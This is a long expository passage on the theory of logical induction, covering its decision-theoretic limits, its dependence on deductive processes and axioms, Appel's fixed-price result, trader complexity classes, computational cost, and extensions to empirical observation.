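Garrabrant thinks a more serious problem is that an action taken because the exploration rule was triggered may have different consequences from the same action taken because it has the highest expected utility. For example, other agents may be able to predict a deliberate choice but not an exploratory one.

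He illustrates this with a version of Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people it expects to turn down a small gain. The agent's utility is now (A_n + 100 × P_n(A_n = 5)) / 1,000. Counted in thousandths, it gets 5 or 10 points for the money it takes, plus 100 times the probability the inductor gave to its taking the 5. With ε at 0.01, an agent that almost always takes the 5 gets about 5 + 99 = 104 points on most days, while one that almost always takes the 10 gets about 10 + 1 = 11.

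The agent nevertheless learns to take the 10. The inductor cannot predict which days the agent will explore on, so each day's price of "A_n = 5" is the same whichever action the agent takes. When the agent compares the days it took the 10 with the days it took the 5, it finds that the 10 earns 5 points more. Its exploration gives it accurate data about exploratory actions, but it needs data on what would happen if it regularly and predictably took the 5.

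The same thing happens in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose an agent that explores plays repeatedly against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate it, and both cooperate at first. When the agent defects at random, the opponent does not predict it and still cooperates, so the agent does better than it would have by cooperating. The agent learns to defect more often, and the opponent learns to expect this and defects more often too. Eventually both defect, even though the agent's choices influenced the opponent throughout.

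### A premise the agent already knows to be false

A predictor strong enough to foresee exploration would remove this difficulty, because it would reward the agent for exploring into the 5 and the agent could learn from that. But Garrabrant shows that conditioning still fails if the agent knows something the predictor does not.

In his second problem, a fair coin toss sets a bit b to 0 or 1. The agent knows b, but the predictor doesn't. As before, the agent gets 5 or 10 points for the money it takes. If b is 1, the agent also gets up to 100 points, depending on how strongly the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the 5 had b been 0. The best policy is to take the 5 when b is 0 and the 10 when b is 1. This gives 5 points in the first case and 110 in the second, an average of 57.5.

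An agent that conditions on what it knows will not follow this policy. When b is 0, there is no bonus to win, so it takes the 10. When b is 1, its choice has no effect on what it would have done if b had been 0, so it again takes the 10. Apart from exploration, it gets 10 points either way. Before learning b, the agent would have wanted to commit to the better policy. Garrabrant regards this as a failure of "reflective stability", because the agent would prefer to replace its way of making decisions.

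A Bayesian agent can solve this problem with updateless decision theory. It uses the prior probabilities it had before learning b to choose a policy, meaning a rule that gives an action for each possible value of b. Here, it would take the 5 when b is 0. Garrabrant writes that nobody knows how to combine this method with logical uncertainty. A logical inductor's prices change as it computes, and they do not come from a fixed prior that the agent could return to.

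## Dependence on the source of proofs and on the axioms

A market is a logical inductor only relative to a deductive process, the program that supplies the reasoner with theorems. Garrabrant and colleagues place few conditions on that program. Each day's list must be finite, a computer must be able to generate it, and nothing on it may later disappear. The process could be a proof-search program or a database to which mathematicians submit machine-checked proofs. The definition doesn't require the sentences to be theorems, so people have also proposed putting observations on the list. The choice of process determines the axioms and the speed and order in which sentences arrive, and all three affect the prices.

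### Speed

A logical inductor exists for every deductive process, however slow. Suppose one process settles the nth claim in some series on day 2^n. A second process releases the same theorems but takes until day 2^m to list what the first had listed by day m. The first settles the tenth claim on day 1,024, and the second on day 2^1,024, a number with 309 digits.

If the claims are all theorems and a fast program can write them down, provability induction applies to both processes, so the price of the nth claim on day n tends to 1 in either case. The inductor with the slower process is much further ahead of its source of proofs only because that source is worse. "Outpaces deduction" therefore means outpacing whichever process someone has chosen. A slow process can also delay learning, because traders who have spotted the pattern must wait longer for each proof before they can safely bet the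 same money again.

A day has no fixed length either. Garrabrant and colleagues call checking the nth sentence on the nth day "rather arbitrary", and show that a moderate change of pace makes no difference in the limit. For example, a sequence of theorems can be split into its even-numbered and odd-numbered members. A fast program can generate each half, so provability induction applies to both, and the inductor eventually gets two new members of the original sequence right per day. The same reasoning covers the sequence whose nth member is number n² of the original, or number 10n³ + 3.

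### Order

Two processes can list the same theorems in the long run but in a different order, so on a given day they can leave different worlds plausible. Even simple arithmetic can be affected, because propositional logic treats a sentence that begins with "for every number x" as a single unit. Suppose a process has listed "for every x, x + 0 = x" but nothing that connects it to particular numbers. A world in which that sentence is true and "7 + 0 = 7" is false remains plausible until the process lists the instance or the rule of logic that yields it.

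LIA uses the deductive process to limit the traders' losses. For example, a copy of a trader with a budget of 1 dollar might buy one share of φ at 0.60 and, the next day, try to buy one share of an unrelated sentence ψ at the same price.

If the process lists φ overnight, the first share is worth 1 dollar in every plausible world, so the copy is 0.40 dollars ahead. Buying ψ would then leave it at most 0.20 dollars behind, so the order goes through in full. If the process won't list φ for another year, the copy has already lost 0.60 dollars in some plausible world. That leaves it only 0.40 dollars to risk, so Budgeter, the part of LIA that enforces the limit, cuts the order to two thirds of a share.

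LIA sets prices by balancing all such orders, so its price for ψ can depend on when the process reached φ, even though the two sentences are unrelated. The difference also carries over to later prices, because a copy whose gains the process has confirmed can then place larger orders.

These differences disappear in the limit for theorems and refuted sentences, because their prices converge to 1 and 0 respectively, regardless of the order in which the proofs arrive. The criterion doesn't guarantee this for independent sentences, because it leaves their limit prices largely undetermined.

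### Axioms

Stronger axioms settle more sentences but always leave some undecided. With Peano arithmetic as the base theory, the limit price of "Peano arithmetic is consistent" lies strictly between 0 and 1. With ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, the limit price is 1, because ZFC proves the sentence. But if ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so an inductor over ZFC gives "ZFC is consistent" a limit price below 1.

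A logical inductor's axioms need not be true. Adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic gives a consistent theory, and every logical inductor over that theory assigns the axiom a limit price of 1. This happens because the logical induction criterion compares prices only with what the deductive process releases.

The choice of axioms matters much less for claims about finite computations. Take an inductor over Peano arithmetic and any computable function f. The probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "no proof of f(n) or fewer symbols derives a contradiction from Peano arithmetic" tends to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues prove the same for every consistent theory whose axioms a program can list, including stronger ones such as ZFC. They concede that this is unimpressive alone, since a program that assumes every theory is consistent until it finds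 a contradiction would do as well. But that program could take a long time to reject an inconsistent theory. By contrast, if a fast program lists theories that are all inconsistent, the probability that the inductor assigns on day n to "the nth theory is inconsistent" tends to 1, even when the shortest contradictions are extremely long.

Consider a program that searches for a contradiction in Peano arithmetic and halts if it finds one. The limit price of "this program halts" is 0 for an inductor over ZFC but above 0 for an inductor over Peano arithmetic. However, for any computable function f, both inductors' prices on day n for "this program halts within f(n) steps" tend to 0 as n grows.

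Someone who is unsure which axioms to adopt can put off the choice by starting with an inductor over pure logic and conditioning on axioms later. This works for set theory too, provided that ZFC is consistent and the language has a spare symbol "∈" for set membership. The user still has to choose axioms before the inductor treats any of them as certain.

### Gains in worlds that are not the true one

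The speed and order of the deductive process matter so much because the logical induction criterion counts a trader's gain in any world that is plausible on a given day, even if the process rules out that world the next day.

Let ψ_n be the false sentence "the sum of 2n ones is odd", and suppose that on day n the process lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic that have proofs of at most n characters. The sentence ψ_n is longer than n characters, so the process has not refuted it by day n. By provability induction, a logical inductor's price for ψ_n on day n must still tend to 0.

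Suppose a market's price for ψ_n on day n is never more than 1/n. For each k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, a trader buys 2^k shares of that day's sentence on day 4^k. These cost at most 2^(-k) dollars, so the trader never spends more than 1 dollar in total. On day 4^10, or 1,048,576, it buys 1,024 shares, which are worth 1,024 dollars in a plausible world where that day's sentence is true. Every share the trader buys will turn out to be worthless, but it still exploits the market because its possible losses are bounded and its holdings can be worth arbitrarily large amounts in plausible worlds.

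A market can therefore fail the criterion by moving too quickly towards the correct price. The argument works for any rate of decline that a program can compute, because the trader can wait longer between purchases. The inductor's prices for these false sentences tend to 0, but no program can compute a rate at which they are sure to fall.

The logical induction criterion counts gains this way because, if traders profited only after collecting a payout, a market could price an independent sentence at 0 without penalty, and nobody could then adopt that sentence as an axiom by conditioning on it.

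A market may be a logical inductor over one deductive process but not over a slower process with the same axioms. Suppose a fast process refutes ψ_n by day n, and a slow one does so only on day 2^n. Take a logical inductor over the fast process, and change it so that each sentence is priced at 0 from the day the fast process refutes it. If a fast program can track which sentences have been refuted, the changed market is still a logical inductor over the fast process. Refuted sentences are worth 0 in every plausible world, so trading them at 0 brings neither gain nor loss, and a trader that exploited the changed market could leave those trades out and exploit the original.

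The changed market is not an inductor over the slow process, because on day n a trader can buy n shares of ψ_n at a price of zero, and in some plausible world those shares are worth n dollars. If two processes each get a head start on a different series of sentences, each of the two resulting markets is an inductor over its own process but not over the other's.

The theorem in *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes* keeps only the prices for days 2^(2^n) and speeds up the deductive process by the same amount. It does not show that these prices are a logical inductor over the process at its original pace.

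### Prices fixed at their limits

A market fixed at the limit prices P_∞ from the first day would not be a logical inductor, even though a logical inductor never learns more than those prices.

Fixing prices at their limits from the start does not formally give a market, because a market must be computable and the limit prices are not. But the definition of exploitation applies to any sequence of prices, and with the standard process for Peano arithmetic, the free-shares trade exploits this one. The fixed prices put ψ_n at 0 from the start, so a trader can collect n free shares of it on day n, before the process has refuted it.

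That trade depends on the process being slow. If gains counted only in worlds consistent with all the axioms, the trade would disappear. In *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, Alex Appel, who posts as Diffractor, describes a trade that would still work after this change, because it uses only independent sentences.

Suppose the language contains symbols for an infinite sequence of bits about which the axioms say nothing. For each m, there are 2^m sentences that each give a possible value for the first m bits, and exactly one of them is true. Assume their prices add up to 1, since otherwise a trader could make a certain profit every day. At least one of them must then cost 2^(-m) dollars or less.

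Appel's trader goes through these sentences in order. Each day it sells everything it bought the day before, then buys 1 dollar's worth of the next sentence. Because the prices never change, it always gets its dollar back and can never be more than 1 dollar behind. By day 2,046 it has reached the cheap sentence at level 10, where its dollar buys at least 1,024 shares and it could be 1,023 dollars ahead. By day 2,097,150 it has gone through level 20 and has been more than a million dollars ahead in some plausible world.

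The gains can all occur in the same world. To construct it, we start with the cheaper of the two one-bit sentences, then take the cheaper of its two continuations, and so on. The price at least halves at every step, so the trader's single-day gains are unbounded in the world with this sequence of bits.

The trade works because prices are fixed, so the trader can always resell a sentence for what it paid. If a market lowers the price of a sentence after the trader buys it, the trader loses part of its dollar, and if this keeps happening, its losses have no limit.

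Peano arithmetic has no spare symbols, so the post builds the bits out of statements about consistency. A commenter pointed out that this construction fails because the consistency of Peano arithmetic plus "Peano arithmetic is consistent" implies the consistency of Peano arithmetic, which makes some combinations of bits impossible. He suggested using sentences that refer to their own place in the tree, as he and Benson-Tilsen had done in earlier work, and the result holds with that change.

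### Two ways to weaken exploitation

Appel wrote, crediting the observation to someone he calls Sam, that the criterion demands both that no trader can profit in every world and that the market not severely underprice anything that might be true. Fixed limit prices meet the first demand but not the second. Appel thought the second demand too strict and proposed two ways to relax it.

One response is to count exploitation only if the trader's worth is unbounded in a set of worlds with positive probability. In Appel's example, no program can list the bits of the world that the cheapest branch leads to. If a program could, uniform non-dogmatism would keep the price of every prefix of that sequence above some fixed level, say 0.001, and a dollar would never buy more than 1,000 shares. It may be unreasonable to require protection against exploitation in worlds that no program can describe.

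The other is to require that the trader's worth tend to infinity. On most days Appel's trader holds a sentence that is false in the world in question, and is 1 dollar behind there. Its worth is high only on isolated days, so it does not meet this requirement.

Neither change is enough alone. If a market always prices each of the 2^m sentences at level m at 2^(-m), as if the bits were coin tosses, then in every world Appel's trader holds the true sentence of each level for one day, and on that day the dollar's worth of shares it bought pays 2^m dollars. The trader's worth is therefore unbounded in every world, so the first change does not stop it from exploiting this market.

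For the second change, the commenter sketched a different trader. For each n, it spends 2^(-n) dollars on the claim that n chosen sentences are all true, picking them so that a share of this claim costs at most 2^(-n) dollars. Each purchase therefore brings at least one share, and the trader spends at most 1 dollar in total. If all the chosen sentences are true, its worth keeps rising. It picks each new sentence from a list of all sentences. If it finds that it chose badly, it sells the affected claims for what it paid and tries the next sentence. The commenter thought the remaining details were routine but did not write them out.

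Making both changes together does allow fixed prices that obey the laws of probability. At such prices, every trade has an average value of zero across all worlds, weighted by those prices. Suppose a trader never fell more than 1 dollar behind, but its worth tended to infinity in worlds with a total probability of 0.01. On some day, it would be worth over 400 dollars in worlds with a total probability of at least 0.005. Its average worth would then be at least 0.005 × 400 − 0.995, or about 1 dollar, when it should be zero.

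### Requiring the criterion for every process

Several years later, a forum participant called Appel's result troubling for the whole theory. Abram Demski replied that he found it puzzling but not damning. He guessed that people dislike the result because they expect learning to lead towards a state of maximal knowledge. He pointed out that logical inductors fit this idea in another way, since they come to trust their later opinions over their present ones.

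His main response was that the criterion in the 2016 paper is too weak in a different respect. It judges a market against a single deductive process, so someone can build the market using advance knowledge of what that process will release. For example, they can fix the price of any one theorem of Peano arithmetic at 1 from the first day, even if its proof appears centuries later. The market remains a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic, because traders can make only a finite profit on paper before the proof arrives.

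Demski proposed judging methods instead of markets. A method takes the lists that a process has released so far and returns today's prices. It meets the universal criterion if, for every deductive process, the prices it returns form a logical inductor relative to that process. A method that fixes the price of a theorem at 1 fails this criterion, because another process can begin with the same lists and later release the theorem's negation. The definition of a process allows this as long as the lists are together consistent in propositional logic.

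LIA meets the universal criterion because it accepts any process and sets each day's prices from the lists released up to that day. Demski thought the paper should have made this universality part of the definition, since he saw it as the only reason the theory is interesting.

The proposal deals well with tailoring, but the other kinds of dependence remain. Under the universal criterion, LIA still sets different prices when theorems arrive in a different order, and a slow source can still delay its learning. A method could also return 0.5 for every sentence during the first billion days, whatever the process, and still meet the universal criterion through its later prices.

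Demski also reported unpublished work on a weaker criterion that constant prices satisfy, and credited Sam Eisenstat with most of the proof. As he remembered it, more markets satisfy the weaker criterion than the original when only a single process is considered, but any method, computable or not, that satisfies the weaker criterion for every process also satisfies the original. If he is right, the markets that satisfy only the weaker criterion rely on knowing in advance what one process will release, and Appel's result matters little.

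The two criteria may coincide because different processes can release the same lists up to a given day. Suppose a trader has a large gain on day n in a world that is plausible but false under the actual process. Some other process has released the same lists up to day n and will go on to release sentences that are true in that world, which makes the gain real under that process. The two processes are indistinguishable on day n, so a method that has to work for both must count the gain. Fixed prices fail for the same reason. One process might list the theorems of Peano arithmetic and add "Peano arithmetic is consistent" on day one million, while another adds the negation. The price of that sentence must tend to 1 under the first and to 0 under the second.

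This is an intuition, not a proof. Demski was recalling the theorem from memory and warned that it might have needed further technical assumptions. When asked to write it up, he agreed that he should, but when asked again later, he said he had not yet done so. As of October 2026, no written proof seems to have appeared, and Appel's result still discourages people. In August 2026, one forum participant gave it as his reason for abandoning logical induction, though he wondered whether he gives up on ideas too easily.

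## Which betting strategies count, and what they cost

The criterion needs a source of theorems and a class of traders to test the prices against, and whether a market passes can depend on the class. Garrabrant and colleagues chose polynomial-time traders for convenience, but linear-time traders, whose number of steps grows only in proportion to n, would also work. The same method would combine these traders into prices, but the resulting market would lack some properties proved for logical inductors, which the paper doesn't list.

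### A market that passes one test and fails another

Let φ_n be the sentence "the sum of 2n² ones is even", with all its ones written out. Every φ_n is a theorem, and the pattern is obvious. But from day 501 onwards, a linear-time trader that may take 1,000 × n steps on day n can't bet on φ_n that day, because the sentence is too long for it to write down. On day 1,000, for example, it can write at most a million symbols, and φ_1000 contains two million ones.

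If we take a market that no linear-time trader can exploit and change the price of φ_n on day n to 0.5, for every n, linear-time traders still can't exploit it. Any given linear-time trader can buy these underpriced theorems only on a limited number of early days, for a limited profit. On later days it has time to write φ_n and look up its day-n price, but that price is always 0.5, so the trader learns nothing from it.

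A trader with 10 × n² steps can write each sentence on the day the price is wrong. It buys a share for 50 cents, waits for the proof, collects a dollar and buys again. It never has more than 50 cents at risk, and its profit grows without limit, so the market fails the quadratic-time test.

A market built to resist linear-time traders may misprice even short sentences. Suppose a program R takes n² steps to produce a 0 or a 1 on input n, with no shortcut that a linear-time program could use. The claim "R returns 1 on input n" is short, but a linear-time trader can only guess whether it is true, so the market may price every claim of this kind at about 0.5. A quadratic-time trader can run R and buy only the true claims. The time hierarchy theorem, proved in the 1960s, guarantees that some questions can be answered in n² steps but not within any fixed multiple of n steps.

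Polynomial-time traders also miss some mispricings that slower traders could exploit. No polynomial-time trader can write out a sum of 2^n ones on day n, so a logical inductor in the full sense of the 2016 paper may price "the sum of 2^n ones is even" at 0.5 on every day n. An exponential-time trader would exploit this.

### Why polynomial time

LIA in its present form cannot admit every trader that a program can compute, because it cuts off programs that exceed their time limits. Without limits, it would have to determine which programs eventually produce an order, and no program can do that in general. LIA therefore needs a class of traders with a list of time limits. Any such class will do, and polynomial time is one of infinitely many.

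Garrabrant and colleagues say they chose polynomial time because it is closed under composition. If one polynomial-time program processes the output of another, the combination still runs in polynomial time. The proofs use this repeatedly, since they build new traders that copy, rewrite or merge the orders of old ones. Linear time is more restrictive, because a program that spends n² steps processing a linear-time trader's orders does not run in linear time.

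The paper's own traders differ a lot in running time. The ones that enforce the laws of probability in the limit can write their orders in about log n steps. The one that proves non-dogmatism takes about n³ log n, well over a linear limit. It could probably be trimmed to fit, because it bets against a price that sinks to 0 and stays low, so it needs to act on only a few days. The clearest loss under a linear limit is in provability induction, which would cover only theorems that a linear-time program can generate.

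The usual models of computation also agree on which problems are solvable in polynomial time, but they can disagree about linear time. A Turing machine with one tape needs about n² steps to check whether a string of n symbols reads the same backwards, because it has to run back and forth along the tape, while a machine with two tapes needs only a fixed multiple of n. A "linear-time inductor" would therefore mean different things on different machines.

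Polynomial time is a poor measure of which traders can be run in practice. A trader that takes n^100 steps on day n counts as efficient, though it needs 10^100 steps on day 10. A trader that takes n^(log log n) steps does not count, because this grows faster than every polynomial. Yet with base-2 logarithms, it takes fewer steps than the first trader until day 2^(2^100). On day one billion, it needs about n^4.9 steps.

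The definition also measures a trader's running time against the day number itself, whereas computer scientists usually measure running time against the number of digits in the input. Day 1,000,000 has seven digits, so a quadratic-time program in the usual sense could run for a few dozen steps that day, while a quadratic-time trader can run for 10^12 steps.

The theorems about polynomial-time traders still hold despite this, but the guarantee that "no efficient trader can exploit these prices" is weaker in one direction and stronger in another than it sounds. The theory also gives no reason to treat the polynomial standard as the only standard of rationality.

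### Continuous orders and sentences about prices

Traders' orders must also vary continuously with prices, which excludes strategies as simple as "buy one share below 0.5, otherwise sell one".

Suppose LIA admitted only that trader. On day 20, MarketMaker searches for a price at which the trader can gain at most 2^(-20) dollars, about a millionth of a dollar, in any world. At 0.49 the trader buys and gains 0.51 if the sentence is true, and at 0.50 it sells and gains 0.50 if the sentence is false. Every other price also lets it gain too much in some world, so the search never ends.

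The trader could be wrong about an ordinary sentence, because its truth doesn't depend on its price. But the trader wins at every price on the self-referring sentence χ, "my price today is below 0.5". Garrabrant and colleagues conclude that a market needs something like continuity to have accurate beliefs about itself.

A continuous trader can imitate the forbidden one closely. It might order 100 × (0.5 − p) shares, buying a full share at a price of 0.49 and selling one at 0.51. If the price is 0.4999, χ is true, but the trader buys only a hundredth of a share and gains half a cent. The trader can replace 100 with a multiplier that grows over time, such as 2^n, and the market must then bring the price closer to 0.5 to keep the gains small.

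The paper interprets the restriction as a limit on how precisely a trader can read prices, so a small enough price change barely affects its orders. It also lists other ways to get the same effect. One is to let a trader accept a range of orders at a single price. At exactly 0.5, the forbidden trader would then accept anything from buying one share to selling one, including no trade, so the market could settle at that price.

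Alternatively, traders might see random samples based on the prices instead of the prices themselves. If χ's price is 0.3, each sample has a 30% chance of being "true". A trader that relies on a few samples may switch abruptly from buying to selling when one of them changes, but the probability of each decision varies smoothly with the price. The market would then have to avoid exploitation with probability 1. Garrabrant and colleagues do not develop these variants, but they suspect that continuity is a general way for limited reasoners to avoid the classic paradoxes of self-reference.

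### Why an inductor must out-compute its traders

Continuity protects a market only from traders who have to read the price of χ from the market, because a trader who can calculate the price in advance doesn't need to react to it.

Let χ_n be the sentence "the price of χ_n on day n is below 0.5", and suppose a polynomial-time program could calculate that price. A trader runs the program before betting. If the price is below 0.5, the trader buys one share, χ_n is true, and it gains more than 50 cents. If the price is 0.5 or more, it sells one share, χ_n is false, and it gains at least 50 cents. Each order is written as a constant rather than a function of prices, so it is trivially continuous. If the trader waits for each bet to settle before placing the next, it never risks more than a dollar and makes at least 50 cents on every bet, forever.

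No logical inductor over a theory that can reason about programs has prices computable in polynomial time. This result doesn't depend on how LIA works, and the same argument applies to other classes of traders. For example, if a market takes n² steps to set its prices, a trader with somewhat more than n² steps can run the market's program and exploit it.

Because of this, the criterion can't be used to judge whether a program that thinks for an hour has sensible beliefs about mathematics by testing it against traders with about the same amount of time. A trader with slightly more than an hour can always run a copy of the program and bet on sentences like χ_n, taking its money without limit whether or not its beliefs are sensible. The test is informative only when the traders have less computing power than the reasoner, and the theory doesn't say how much less is appropriate. It therefore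 gives no standard for two mathematicians, or two trading programs, working with equal resources.

Traders can use the market's prices in their orders, so a trader that cannot work out whether a hard sentence is true can use the inductor's price for a related one. A fast trader can therefore draw on far more computation than it performs. But its orders must vary continuously with the prices, which limits how precisely it can use them.

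The argument from χ_n shows only that an inductor needs more than polynomial time, but LIA uses far more than that. On day n it runs the first n programs on its list, each up to its own time limit. If the tenth program has a limit of n^100, day 10 may take 10^100 steps. To enforce the budgets, LIA must also work out each trader's net worth in every plausible world on every earlier day.

Then MarketMaker searches for prices by brute force. On day 30 it can let the traders gain at most about a billionth of a dollar, so it needs prices accurate to roughly nine decimal places. For one sentence, it could find such a price quickly by repeatedly halving the interval in which buying turns into selling. For ten sentences, there are about 10^90 lists of prices at that precision. Computer scientists know of no fast general method for finding a balance point among many prices, and the paper doesn't offer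 one.

A rival framework, in which hypotheses bid for control of an agent's decisions, needs much less extra computation. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) shows that if each hypothesis takes on the order of g(t) steps at time t, the agent can run in about g(t) × q(t) steps, where q grows without limit but almost as slowly as one likes. The agent does this by activating hypotheses slowly. For example, if ten are active by the millionth decision and each needs at most 5 × g(t) steps, simulating them takes at most 50 × g(t) steps.

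LIA could ration its traders in the same way, though it would learn more slowly. The computation needed to run them would then grow only slightly faster than polynomially, but LIA would still have to search for prices. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to LIA, because the rival agent only has to choose among options, while LIA has to keep a whole system of prices in balance.

### No way to direct the effort

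A user can't direct a logical inductor to work on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. LIA prices whichever sentences its traders trade, most of which have nothing to do with prime numbers, and it has no procedure for deciding which ones should get more computing time. Garrabrant and colleagues say that it does no "metalevel reasoning", a term from artificial intelligence for thinking about what to think about.

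Since the criterion allows theorems to arrive in any order, the user could choose a deductive process that releases facts about primes first. They could also put traders that specialise in number theory near the front of the list. But they would have to know in advance which facts and strategies bear on the conjecture, which is much of what a mathematician working on it is trying to find out.

A short comment on the forum post *variations of the garrabrant inductor* proposes a way for the inductor to work this out itself. To decide a sentence φ, it would first run the traders on φ and later on other sentences, choosing each with probability proportional to how much its price influences the price of φ. For example, if φ were Goldbach's conjecture and changing the price of a claim about gaps between primes moved φ's price a lot, traders would spend more time on that claim.

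The commenter thought it would be hard to prove that this speeds up the decision, and did not know whether it would work in practice. A proof would have to compare two waiting times, and no program can predict either one in general. Another problem is that the scheme would measure influence from early prices, which may be meaningless.

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a separate algorithm that works on Goldbach's conjecture and queries a partly trained inductor about which other facts are likely to be related, and how. Occasionally the algorithm would train the inductor further, when it judged that to be the best use of its time. They call these ideas "purely speculative". The separate algorithm would make all the decisions about where to spend effort, and logical induction includes no theory of how to make them well.

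### A practical version with few, fast traders

The paper also outlines an experiment that would take a narrow domain and a collection of traders that run in constant or linear time, and replace the brute-force search with a standard approximation method such as gradient descent, which improves a guess by many small steps. Garrabrant and colleagues say it "remains to be tested" whether the result would learn to respect logical patterns. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a test. A full Python implementation of LIA exists, but its purpose is to explain the theory.

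A small example shows why the idea is attractive. A market contains only φ and ¬φ, at prices p and q, and has two traders. The first pushes the prices toward a sum of 1 by ordering 1 − p − q shares of each sentence. The second uses evidence about φ alone and orders 0.7 − p shares of it. Both prices start at 0.40, and in each round each price moves by half the number of shares ordered. After one round the prices are 0.65 and 0.50, and after twenty they are within half a cent of 0.70 and 0.30. The price of ¬φ ends up right although neither trader had a separate estimate of it, and the calculation takes only a few dozen multiplications.

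For these two traders, adjusting the prices this way is the same as gradient descent on the sum of two squared errors, so the prices always settle if the steps are small enough. With other traders they may not. Suppose a single trader orders q − 0.5 shares of φ and 0.5 − p shares of an unrelated sentence ψ, whose price is now q. At prices of 0.5 and 0.5 it orders nothing, so the market should rest there. But if the prices start at 0.6 and 0.5, the same procedure moves them around that point in a widening spiral, about 12 per cent further away each round, until they reach the limits of 0 and 1. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't stop it. Brute-force search would eventually find the resting point, but a practical version can't rely on brute force.

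## Combining mathematical reasoning with observation

Garrabrant and colleagues note that people usually face logical uncertainty and uncertainty about the world together. Their 2016 paper, "Logical Induction", deals only with logical uncertainty, but they suggest that the same method could handle both.

An inductor needs basic true-or-false sentences, the words "and", "or" and "not" to combine them, and a process that releases facts about the sentences. Some sentences could stand for the bits of a webcam image and the rest for claims of arithmetic. If the camera pointed at a screen where a slow program printed its results, the inductor might identify the program from its early results and then predict later ones before anyone could compute them. Garrabrant and colleagues left this idea to future work.

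### What the limit prices achieve on data

The paper does prove one theorem about data. Suppose the language contains symbols b_1, b_2, b_3 and so on that the base theory never mentions, and read b_i as "the ith bit is 1". Write P_∞(01101) for the limit price of "not b_1, and b_2, and b_3, and not b_4, and b_5", and likewise for other strings. Let M be the universal semimeasure, Solomonoff's predictor. Then there is a constant C above 0 such that, for every finite string σ,

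P_∞(σ) > C × M(σ).

To see why, suppose that however small a fraction we name, some string has a limit price below that fraction of its probability under M. A trader looks for strings priced at less than a millionth of their probability under M, and spends a thousandth of a dollar on them. Averaged using M's probabilities, the shares it buys are worth at least 1,000 dollars, so there must be a world in which they are worth that much. This world is plausible, because the base theory contains nothing about the bits. By repeating the trade with ever smaller fractions and stakes, the trader could spend less than 1 dollar in total and still have no limit on its possible gains. (M is uncomputable, but a program can approximate it from below, so the trader never overestimates a string.)

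The inequality limits how often the limit prices can be badly wrong. If a 20-bit program generates the data, M gives every initial stretch of the data a probability of at least about 2^(-20). Nobody knows the value of C, but if it were 1/1,024, the limit prices would give every initial stretch a probability of at least about 2^(-30). A stretch's probability is the product of the probabilities of its bits, each given the earlier ones. Every factor of 1/2 or less at least halves the product, so at most about 30 bits in the whole infinite sequence can have a probability of 1/2 or less given the earlier ones.

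However, the theorem describes a reasoner with unlimited time to think between observations. It predicts the 31st bit from the first 30 by dividing one limit price by another, and those prices are available only after the market has run forever. Suppose that on day n the screen shows, in binary, the digit of π at position Ack(n, n). A program generates these digits, so the limit prices predict all but finitely many of their bits well. A reasoner with only n days to think should still be uncertain about the digit, and the theorem doesn't constrain the day-n prices it would have to use.

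### Letting data into the market

The definition requires that a program be able to generate everything the deductive process releases, but no program can generate the tosses of a real coin. Garrabrant and colleagues mention in passing that one could give an inductor a source of randomness by adding one random bit to the market each day, but they do not develop the construction. The requirement is probably the least serious obstacle. LIA sets each day's prices from the lists released so far, so it could read them from a live feed, and the proof that no fast trader exploits it does not seem to depend on where the lists came from.

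A bigger difficulty is that traders have no access to observed data, because the only variables in their formulas are prices. In mathematics, a trader can also work out what the deductive process has released by running the theorem prover. The trader used to prove the theorem on pseudorandom sequences does this to check which of its earlier bets have settled. A trader cannot do the same for observations from a source such as a webcam, because it has no program that reproduces them.

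Prices may also be slow to reflect what the camera saw. In LIA, the list of released sentences affects only Budgeter, which limits each trader's losses. MarketMaker, which sets the prices, does not use the list. If the camera shows that bit 1,000 is a 1, traders who bet on 0 run out of money and traders who bet on 1 can place larger orders. The price of b_1000 then tends to 1, but it may still be near 0.5 when a trader needs that bit to predict the next one. A designer could avoid this by fixing the price of each observed bit at 0 or 1 on the day it arrives.

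Most of the theorems about statistical patterns also assume that the base theory decides the sentences in question, but it decides nothing about coin tosses. Adding the results as axioms makes each toss decidable, and Garrabrant and colleagues point out that the tosses of a fair coin are then, with probability 1, pseudorandom with frequency 1/2. But they also assume that a program can list the axioms, so their theorem does not cover this case.

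Another theorem in the paper shows that an inductor's average price matches the frequency of truth, even on an erratic sequence, if a fast program can work out how each prediction turned out before the next one is due. The theorem does not apply to someone who forecasts rain and gets feedback by looking out of the window every morning, because no program can calculate yesterday's rain from the date.

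Guarantees about chance events must also allow for bad luck. A fair coin flipped once a day could land heads every time. A market that always priced heads at 0.50 would then lose 50 cents a day to a trader who bought one share of heads each day, although its prices were correct. The strongest possible guarantee is that this happens with probability 0.

Some questions about the world are never answered. Suppose a box holds two balls each day, always of the same colour, and a camera shows only one of them. The market prices "today's hidden ball is red" at 0.10, even on days when the visible ball is red. A trader who bets that the colours match is never paid, and in a plausible world where the hidden balls are blue, it loses 10 cents on every share. Because its possible losses must be limited, it has to stop buying eventually, and the market can keep the price at 0.10 forever. Independent sentences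 cause the same problem in mathematics, but such questions are much more common in ordinary life. For example, nobody finds out whether a patient who took a drug would have recovered without it.

### Two ways to tell an inductor a fact

Suppose the camera reports a fact ψ that is consistent with the base theory. We can release ψ through the deductive process and continue running LIA, or leave the process unchanged and replace today's prices with prices conditional on ψ.

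Adding ψ to the deductive process and conditioning prices on ψ both give a logical inductor over the base theory plus ψ. The first does because LIA works with any deductive process, and the second does because of the theorem on conditional prices. The two inductors therefore agree in the limit about every sentence that the base theory and ψ together prove or refute. They may still disagree about any sentence on a given day, and about independent sentences even in the limit.

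Suppose two traders with equal weight disagree about φ. At price p, trader A orders 0.2 − p shares and trader B orders 0.5 − p, so their orders cancel at a price of 0.35. If the price of ψ is 0.50 and the price of "φ and ψ" is 0.30, conditioning on ψ immediately moves the price of φ from 0.35 to 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60.

Suppose the process releases ψ instead, and trader A has bet its whole budget against ψ. Budgeter stops A from trading, so B alone sets the price of φ, which moves to 0.50. (This leaves out traders that would exploit the fact that φ and "φ and ψ" are now worth the same.) The price rises because A, which was wrong about ψ, had also been keeping the price of φ down, whether or not the two sentences are related.

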